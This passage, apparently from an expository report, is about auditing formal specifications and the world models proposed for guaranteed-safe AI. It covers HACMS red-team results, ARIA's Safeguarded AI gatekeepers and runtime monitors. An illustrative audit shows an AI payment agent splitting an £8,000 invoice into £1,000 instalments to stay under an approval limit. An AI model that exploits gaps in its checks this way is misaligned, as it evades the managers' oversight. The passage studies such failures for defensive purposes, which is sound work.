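For each part, an engineer chooses a measure of how far the part is from rest, called a Lyapunov function, and proves that this measure shrinks except to the extent that outside inputs push it up. For the connections between parts, the engineer proves that the parts' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings, satisfy every part's assumptions. If all these proofs succeed, the whole system has a guarantee of the same form, and an engineer can use it as one part of a larger system.

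But each connection can use up some of the shrinking, and these amounts add up. If two connections each use 40%, 20% is left and the system still settles. A third such connection would bring the total to 120%, and the proof would fail. The system might still be stable, but the engineer would need a better proof or weaker connections. A reviewer can't find this problem by checking connections separately, because each uses only 40%.

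The rule also covers machines that move in discrete steps. In these machines, a part's output depends only on its current state, so a bad input can't affect the output until the next step. Circular reasoning is sound here because of this one-step delay. Capucci and Myers present the mathematics and leave practical tools to later work.

### Whether structure helps people read

Contracts reduce what a reviewer has to read, but dividing a text may also make it easier to understand. Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997), in *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications*, tested this with 65 computing students who had taken about 40 hours of classes in Z. Each student read one of three versions of a specification for an office telephone directory. The versions had the same content but divided it differently into schemas, the named blocks that Z uses:

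| Version | Lines | Students | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large schema | 121 | 23 | 20.5 |
| Six main schemas of about 20 lines | 159 | 23 | 26.7 |
| 18 small schemas | 165 | 19 | 27.5 |

The students had an hour to answer 20 questions. They had to find lines, explain symbols, relate the text to the directory and add a feature. Both divided versions led to better scores than the undivided one, even though they were over 30% longer.

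The evidence for dividing the text at all is fairly good but not overwhelming. In simple pairwise tests, the undivided version differed significantly from each of the others. A stricter test that allowed for the three comparisons required a difference of 6.6 points for significance, and the six-schema version differed from the undivided one by 6.1. The six-schema and 18-schema versions did not differ significantly, though the effect of using the smaller schemas could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7.

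Even with the best version, the average student earned less than half the marks. The directory was tiny by industrial standards, and Finney and colleagues say it isn't clear that the results apply to larger systems. They did not record how long students took, and suspected that many small schemas spread through a document could slow readers down. An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring the comprehensibility of Z specifications* (Finney, Rennolls and Fedorec, 1998), timed three of its questions, but it varied comments and variable names as well as structure.

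Finney and colleagues describe a study by Mitchell and others, who reorganised a published Z specification to separate what the system does from how it presents this to users. This made the system as a whole easier to understand but its individual parts harder. A review team might therefore want one version for the person who checks the whole and another for the people who check the parts.

### Extracting only the relevant definitions

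Slicing makes a separate version of the specification for each question a reviewer has. A tool starts from the value the question is about, follows its dependencies, and leaves out everything that can't affect that value. Unlike a contract, a slice doesn't require the author to plan for it.

To answer "which transfers are permitted?" for the bank's specification, a reviewer needs only four of the nine definitions: `permitted`, `available`, `limit` and the definition of a state. A payments expert who reads these four has a good chance of noticing that `available` counts uncleared cheques. For the question "can a transfer change the total?", the tool keeps seven definitions. A person can see that the total stays the same whether or not the bank permits the transfer, but the tool keeps `permitted` and everything it uses because `transfer` depends on `permitted`.

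Mittermeir and Bollin (2003), in *Demand-driven Specification Partitioning*, report that in practice the reduction from slicing varied between specifications but could be marked for larger ones. Slicing may help less when a specification is as densely connected as Tokeneer's, because a slice could easily include much of the text.

*The Efficiency of Specification Fragments* (Bollin, 2004) analysed how efficient slices are for typical comprehension tasks. *Maintaining Formal Specifications* (Bollin, 2005) applied the method to maintenance, where people often need to know what a proposed change would affect. A slice is useful only to someone who already has a question, and it can't include a requirement that nobody wrote. Reviewers should therefore use slices to investigate specific concerns, and still have someone read the whole text.

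### A helicopter with software that nobody verified

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In the HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA used it to test whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. The engineers did not try to verify all of its software. They first tried their design on a small quadcopter, and Boeing then arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way.

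The mission computer, which communicated with the ground and directed the flight plan, ran seL4 with two isolated partitions. One contained the verified security-critical code, including the code for all communication with the ground station. The other contained Linux and, on the quadcopter, a camera program, both unverified.

For the quadcopter, the team also attached contracts to the parts in a model of the whole system and used a tool called AGREE to combine them. Fisher and colleagues report proofs of three properties of the quadcopter:

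- Its software never misuses memory.
- It ignores every message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorised sender.
- Every valid message that reaches it eventually has its effect on the motors.

The words "that reaches it" matter in the last property, because an attacker can still jam the radio.

A "red team" of professional hackers tested the vehicles before and after this work, with six weeks and full access to the documents and source code each time. Before the changes, it found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of the quadcopter in flight. Afterward, it couldn't break into either aircraft remotely. Even when the engineers gave it full control of the Linux partition, it couldn't get out of that partition or disrupt the flight. In one test, it destroyed the camera program from inside the quadcopter during a flight, but everything needed for flying kept working.

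These results are good evidence because the same team had succeeded against the original vehicles. Klein and colleagues rightly add that the results do not prove security. The team had limited time, and the tests excluded hardware attacks and attacks that required physical access. The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

The design saved reviewers so much work because the critical code assumed nothing about how Linux behaved. seL4 limited the harm Linux could do even if an attacker controlled it completely, so nobody had to read Linux or write a contract for it. In a later phase, the engineers added a verified "geofence", which overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a permitted area. A reviewer can judge that requirement without understanding how the rest of the software chooses a route.

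Isolation works this well only when the critical part doesn't need correct information from the unverified part. If the helicopter used its camera to avoid power lines, a faulty camera program could cause a crash even while confined to its partition. The flight software's contract would have to include an assumption about what the camera program reports, and somebody would have to show that the assumption was true or that the helicopter could fly safely even if the assumption was false.

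## Whether world models for AI agents can be audited

The helicopter's engineers could leave Linux unverified because the flight software didn't depend on it. Isolation helps less with an AI agent whose job is to charge batteries or pay invoices, because the agent has to affect the outside world and any harm would happen there. Before anyone can prove that its actions are acceptable, somebody has to describe their effects.

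### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three components for AI systems whose failure could be dangerous. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier has to show that the system meets the specification within the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of failure.

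Suppose an AI agent charges a battery that becomes dangerous above 45°C. Once a minute it measures the temperature and switches the charger on or off. A very simple version of the proposal might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| World model | a minute of charging raises the temperature by at most 0.4°C, and with the charger off the temperature doesn't rise |
| Safety specification | the temperature never exceeds 45°C |
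| The agent's behaviour | it charges only if the temperature is 44°C or less |

If the battery starts cool, the proof takes one line, because charging can never bring it above 44.4°C. But in a warehouse at 50°C, the battery would warm up even with the charger off. Checking the proof would not reveal this, but a battery engineer could notice it by reading the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. The 0.4°C limit is cautious in this way because the real rise may be smaller. The agent can remain an unreadable neural network as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe. They argue that a readable world model may be easier to create than a readable agent, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. The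 comparison is fair for chess, whose rules people wrote, but it may not hold for a warehouse, because nobody wrote the rules that govern what happens there.

They place world models on a scale according to how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column is an interpretation of what each level leaves for people to check:

| Level | World model | What people could check |
|---|---|---|
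| 0 | none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | the system's behaviour in tests |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can read | its predictions |
| 2 | a learned system that generates models of cause and effect | samples, and whether it takes known scientific models seriously enough |
| 3 | models of cause and effect, with probabilities, that human experts have fully audited | every definition |
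| 4 | models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | the laws and the statement of the proof |
| 5 | none, because the safety specification must hold in every possible world | the safety specification |

Level 4 is like refinement, with physics as the detailed description and the world model as the abstract one. Human review matters most at Level 3, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't explain how experts would carry out a full audit or how large a model they could handle. They expect one system to mix levels. Its designers might use Level 5 for its sensors and a much weaker level for its dealings with people.

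The proposal has a similar scale for safety specifications. At one of its higher levels, AI writes a specification in parts and people audit every part. As with contracts, somebody would also have to check that the parts together describe what people want.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The 2024 plan was to build "gatekeepers", which would check an AI agent's behaviour against a world model and a safety specification. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would lead to agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. By April 2025 it was funding nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

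The programme has since dropped its machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities without special training. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for the strand went to tools instead. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

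ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

Cybersecurity needs a much narrower world model than a hospital or a power grid does. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these projects, attacks made purely by sending data to a computer are bounded and can in principle be fully characterised. The call excludes attacks that trick people, tamper with suppliers or exploit physical side effects of the hardware. By its estimate, purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. This narrow scope makes sense for a programme with little time left, but success there would be weak evidence that anyone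 can audit a model that includes people.

Ammann's thesis is clear about what remains for people to do. As AI takes over the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to understand and audit carefully. The programme is therefore looking for tools that:

- help people and AI write world models together, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formal text
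- draw out goals and assumptions that people hold but haven't stated
- show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions
- direct attention to the most important decisions and record where each one came from
- help teams revise a model as they learn more
- check during operation whether observations still fit the model.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an earlier call for proposals, also asked for a way to look through sample sequences of events that a model allows. An expert who can't read the battery model's formulas might still object to a sequence in which the battery stays cool in a hot warehouse.

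The same call included a plan to judge these tools by reviews from their users within the programme. Such reviews are a poor measure of whether a tool helps people find errors, since people can like a notation that they misread. It would be much more informative to plant errors in a world model and count how many of them reviewers find with and without the tool.

The cybersecurity projects have a better test. In its call, ARIA accepts that a specification may be incomplete and that its assumptions may fail in use, so an independent red team will attack each verified system. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. A successful attack on a system with a valid proof would reveal something the specification or its assumptions left out.

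Much of the published work concerns the mathematics. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists separate projects led by Capucci and Myers. Their rule for combining stable parts could help engineers build a large model from smaller ones. The theory teams are also supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. Reviewers of every world model written in those languages would depend on that definition, but experts would need to review it only once.

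The most direct work on review comes from HASH, the company that leads the programme's research on how people and AI work together. *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026) describes Brunch, a tool for writing and auditing formal models, and Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for diagrams of processes that run at the same time. ARIA reports that the HASH team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Interviews are a good way to learn what a model should contain, but they don't measure how many mistakes people find in the finished model.

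### How world models differ from earlier specifications

The specifications of kernels, processors and tax programs had advantages that many world models would lack. In this table, the entries for the last three rows are rough judgments:

| Specification | Size | Authority to check against | Tests | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 4,900 lines in 2009 | the developers' intentions | run the kernel | when developers add features |
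| Arm v8-A processors | 40,461 published lines | the processor's designers | over 11,000 existing programs | with new versions |
| French income tax | 92,000 lines of M | the law and the courts | cases written by lawyers | every year |
| One type of battery | perhaps hundreds of lines | measurements | laboratory experiments | as the battery ages |
| A company's payments | perhaps dozens to thousands of rules | company policy and contracts | past payments | with staff, suppliers and policy |
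| A national economy | unknown | no single authority | few safe experiments | constantly, partly in response to AI |

Settling disagreements about what a world model should say may be harder than coping with its size. When Reid found two conflicting descriptions, he could ask Arm's designers, who knew which was right. Nobody can settle a disagreement between two economists about how a wage rise affects employment in the same way. They can look at past data, but an AI agent may act in ways that have no precedent.

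A world model also has to fit something that its authors can't change. When the seL4 kernel didn't match its specification, the developers could correct either one, but any mismatch between a battery and its world model is an error in the model.

The earlier systems' assumptions about hardware, networks and disks were already small world models, and most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found came from wrong assumptions of this kind. A world model for an AI agent would consist largely of such assumptions.

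An agent that searches for the best plan can also make a rare omission in its world model matter much more. Suppose the model counts 1,000 plans as safe, but one of them causes harm that the model leaves out. An agent that picked a plan at random would choose the harmful one 0.1% of the time. If the harmful plan also scores best on the agent's objective, an agent that searches for the best plan will choose it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the same danger in safety specifications, where a measure of harm that works in normal situations may fail once a powerful system optimises against it.

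These problems are smaller for a narrow model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes among its near-term goals a machine that makes DNA to order but provably can't make certain pathogens. A programmer can check how the machine compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and biologists can review the list. A more ambitious example in the paper would keep the risk of harm from any sequence below a set limit. Its world model would have to describe how molecular structures cause disease, so reviewers would have to judge a large part of biology.

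### An illustrative audit of a payment agent

A company's payments are more complex than a battery but less complex than an economy. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices, and a gatekeeper blocks every payment that breaks the safety specification. The company, rules and times below are invented. In the rules, s is the state of the company's records, p is a payment, i is an invoice, and amounts are in pounds.

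```
World model
 1  paid(s, i)             =  sum of the payments for i in payments(s)
 2  owed(s, i)             =  total(i) − paid(s, i)
 3  known(s, p)            =  payee(p) is in suppliers(s)
 4  matches(p)             =  payee(p) is the sender of invoice(p)
 5  payments(after(s, p))  =  payments(s) with p added
 6  balance(after(s, p))   =  balance(s) − amount(p)

Safety specification: the agent may make payment p only if
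 7  amount(p) > 0
 8  known(s, p)
 9  matches(p)
10  amount(p) ≤ owed(s, invoice(p))
11  amount(p) > 1000  →  approved(s, p)
12  balance(after(s, p)) ≥ 20000
```

Rule 11 requires a manager to approve any payment over £1,000. Rule 10 allows the agent to pay an invoice in instalments, but never to pay more than the company still owes.

**Counting.** The rules define five terms: `paid`, `owed`, `known`, `matches` and `after`. They also use nine basic terms that no rule defines, such as `amount`, `total` and `approved`, whose values come from the company's records. And they depend on at least five unwritten assumptions:

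- The bank carries out each payment exactly once.
- Nobody else takes money out of the account.
- The invoices in the records are genuine.
- The supplier list contains the right bank details.
- Only a manager can record an approval.

**Planning the reading.** Two minutes per rule is about the pace of the programmers who judged one-line assertions for Kaufman and colleagues. The other times are guesses:

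| Item | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Basic terms | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Assumptions | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Each reader needs about an hour and a half. Checking the assumptions takes more than half of that time, because somebody has to ask the bank what happens when a connection fails and find out who can edit the supplier list. As with the bank's transfers, one reader should know the notation and the other payments, including how people commit fraud.

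**Removing a safeguard.** Without looking at the rules, the reviewers write down a requirement that no supplier ever receives more than the total of its own invoices. They then delete rule 10 and have a tool search for a way to break this requirement. The tool finds that the agent can pay a £600 invoice twice. With rule 10 restored, the tool can prove the requirement, so the rule prevents the overpayment. If the search had found nothing, either another rule would have provided the same protection or the requirement would have been too weak to reveal the effect of deleting rule 10.

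**Finding a missing case.** Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for £8,000 and no manager has approved it. The agent makes eight payments of £1,000:

| Payment | Amount | Owed beforehand | Needs approval? | Paid in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000 | £8,000 | no | £1,000 |
| 2 | £1,000 | £7,000 | no | £2,000 |
| 8 | £1,000 | £1,000 | no | £8,000 |

If the account holds enough money, every payment satisfies all twelve rules, even though £8,000 has left without approval. If the agent is told to pay on time and the managers are slow to approve payments, splitting the payment is an effective way to follow its instructions, so it could do this without a bad motive.

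Removing safeguards wouldn't have exposed this gap. Without rule 11, the agent could make a single payment of £8,000, so a test for large payments would detect the deletion and the rule would seem to work. Somebody with experience of fraud would be more likely to find the gap, because splitting a payment to stay below an approval limit is an old trick. They could state the requirement that no more than £1,000 goes towards any invoice without approval. A tool could then find a counterexample with only two payments, one of £1,000 and one of £1.

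The reviewers could correct the rule like this:

```
11  paid(s, invoice(p)) + amount(p) > 1000  →  approved(s, p)
```

Now the second payment needs approval, but a supplier who sends eight invoices for £1,000 each can still collect £8,000 without approval. A monthly limit per supplier would prevent that, but it would also delay payments to honest suppliers who send many small invoices. Reviewers can't use a tool to decide whether the extra protection is worth the delay, so they have to ask the people who set the company's policy.

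An agent that never pays anyone also satisfies all twelve rules, so the company would need a separate requirement to pay suppliers on time.

### The same audit with 1,200 rules

Suppose the company extends the model to hiring, contracts, taxes and stock, until it has 1,200 rules. If everything grows in proportion, there are also 900 basic terms and 500 assumptions. These figures are as illustrative as the earlier ones:

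| Step | 12 rules | 1,200 rules | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules and basic terms | 42 minutes | 70 hours | find each definition and show examples |
| Check the assumptions | 50 minutes | 83 hours | monitor some of them during operation |
| Compare pairs of rules | 66 pairs | 719,400 pairs | search for conflicts |
| Remove each safety condition in turn | 6 tests | 600 tests | run them all |
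| Look for missing cases | one meeting | unknown | suggest cases, and search once somebody has stated a requirement |

Reading takes a hundred times as long, about 153 hours for each reader, or 38 working days at four hours a day. A company could still justify that much time for an important system. The real total could be lower, because a large model would probably reuse many of its basic terms, or higher, because readers would have to look up and remember more definitions.

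The number of pairs grows about ten-thousandfold, so people can't compare them all. Software can search for rules that conflict, as it did for aircraft requirements. Removing safety conditions is also easy to automate. At a minute each, 600 tests would take one computer ten hours. Removing two conditions at a time would take 179,700 tests, or about 30 hours on a hundred computers. People would still have to look at the removals that didn't cause any requirement to fail. If there were 60 of these among the 600, reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take another 15 hours.

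Proofs are much less of an obstacle than they were when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues said that even simple guarantees about software took a great deal of highly specialised work, and they hoped AI would reduce it. Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries show that AI can now do so.

Automation helps least with finding missing cases. An AI critic could well suggest split payments, since fraud manuals describe them, but it is less likely to have information that this company's warehouse manager approves a relative's invoices. No one person knows hiring, tax, contracts and stock well enough to judge all 1,200 rules. The company could divide the model among specialists, but a payment split between the stock and repair budgets might look normal to each of them.

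If 5% of the model changes every month, each reader needs almost 8 hours a month to read the changed parts. If each of the 60 changed rules also affects ten others, up to 600 more rules need rechecking, which could take another 20 hours. Ammann's thesis describes a database that would help, because it could reject any change that comes without a proof that the required properties still hold. But it couldn't detect that an unwritten assumption had become false, for example because the bank had started retrying failed payments.

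### Objections and replies

Critics of the proposal object mainly to what it would require people to model. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likens one proposal's requirements to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, but doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety.

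Proponents reply that they don't need a complete or certain model. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, points out that the proposal aims for a measurable limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version. Suppose the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. Then:

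> probability that the system meets its safety specification ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the limit is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But a guarantee of 99% for an agent that acts every minute for a year would need ε to be below about 1 in 50 million. Years of measurements from thousands of similar batteries might support an ε that small for a battery, but ε for an economy would be a guess, and the result would be no more reliable than that guess.

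Another reply is to choose systems that people can model. In the comments on Dickson's post, a proponent writes that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design particular systems to be verifiable. This argument is convincing for firewalls, chargers and payment limits. It doesn't help with an existing hospital or city, which nobody designed with proofs in mind.

**Human behaviour** is a harder objection to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to make a model of people both readable and accurate. They propose specifying a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A model for a self-driving car, for instance, might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. Engineers can read and check that rule without knowing any psychology. But if the car needs two seconds to stop,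 it has to stay more than 6 metres from every pedestrian, so it could hardly use an ordinary street. A narrower range would make the car useful again, but somebody would have to justify excluding the other movements.

This method has the most trouble with an AI that talks to people. A commenter on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything a person might do. A model that allows people to do anything after reading a message is sound, but no message is provably safe under it, because it allows the reader to do something terrible. A tighter model would need a reliable theory of persuasion.

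**Learned models** pose a different problem because a neural network has no definitions to read. A learned system at Level 2 may generate readable models, but far too many for anyone to read them all. If 1% of the models share a dangerous mistake and reviewers read 100 at random, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring models that software can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. That would make each model easier to read, but the translation would still leave out anything the model leaves out.

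They also argue that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be right, but it doesn't follow that people could audit those models. The AI's knowledge of the world might be spread across billions of numbers, but auditors would need it in a form they can understand.

Even a perfect world model wouldn't settle disputes over what counts as "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people disagree about borderline cases. If the payment agent delays an invoice to protect the company's balance, the company may consider the delay a safeguard, while a small supplier that can't pay its staff considers it harm. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further, arguing that specifying correct behaviour faces theoretical limits as well as practical ones.

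One response is to avoid general terms such as "harm". Reviewers can easily judge "the battery stays below 45°C", and a car's designers can require it not to hit anyone without defining harm. Where people must choose between interests, Ammann's thesis proposes procedures for affected groups to deliberate about acceptable risks. AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different results, as with two translations of a law. But a safety specification for a general assistant would need many such decisions, and some groups would still disagree afterward.

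**Monitoring during operation** is part of the reply to nearly all of these objections. If observations stop fitting the world model, a simple backup system can take over and bring everything to a safe state. The proof guarantees safety only if the world model is right, and monitoring can reveal signs that it is wrong. A critic commenting on Ammann's post thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection overlooks the condition on the guarantee.

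A monitor on the battery would detect the temperature rising while the charger was off and could start a fan before the battery reached 45°C. A monitor on the payment agent could compare the account balance with the world model's prediction after every payment. If the balance should be £49,400 after a £600 payment but is £48,800, the bank has probably paid twice, and the monitor can stop the agent after one mistake. It would not have stopped the eight payments of £1,000, because each had the effect that the world model predicted.
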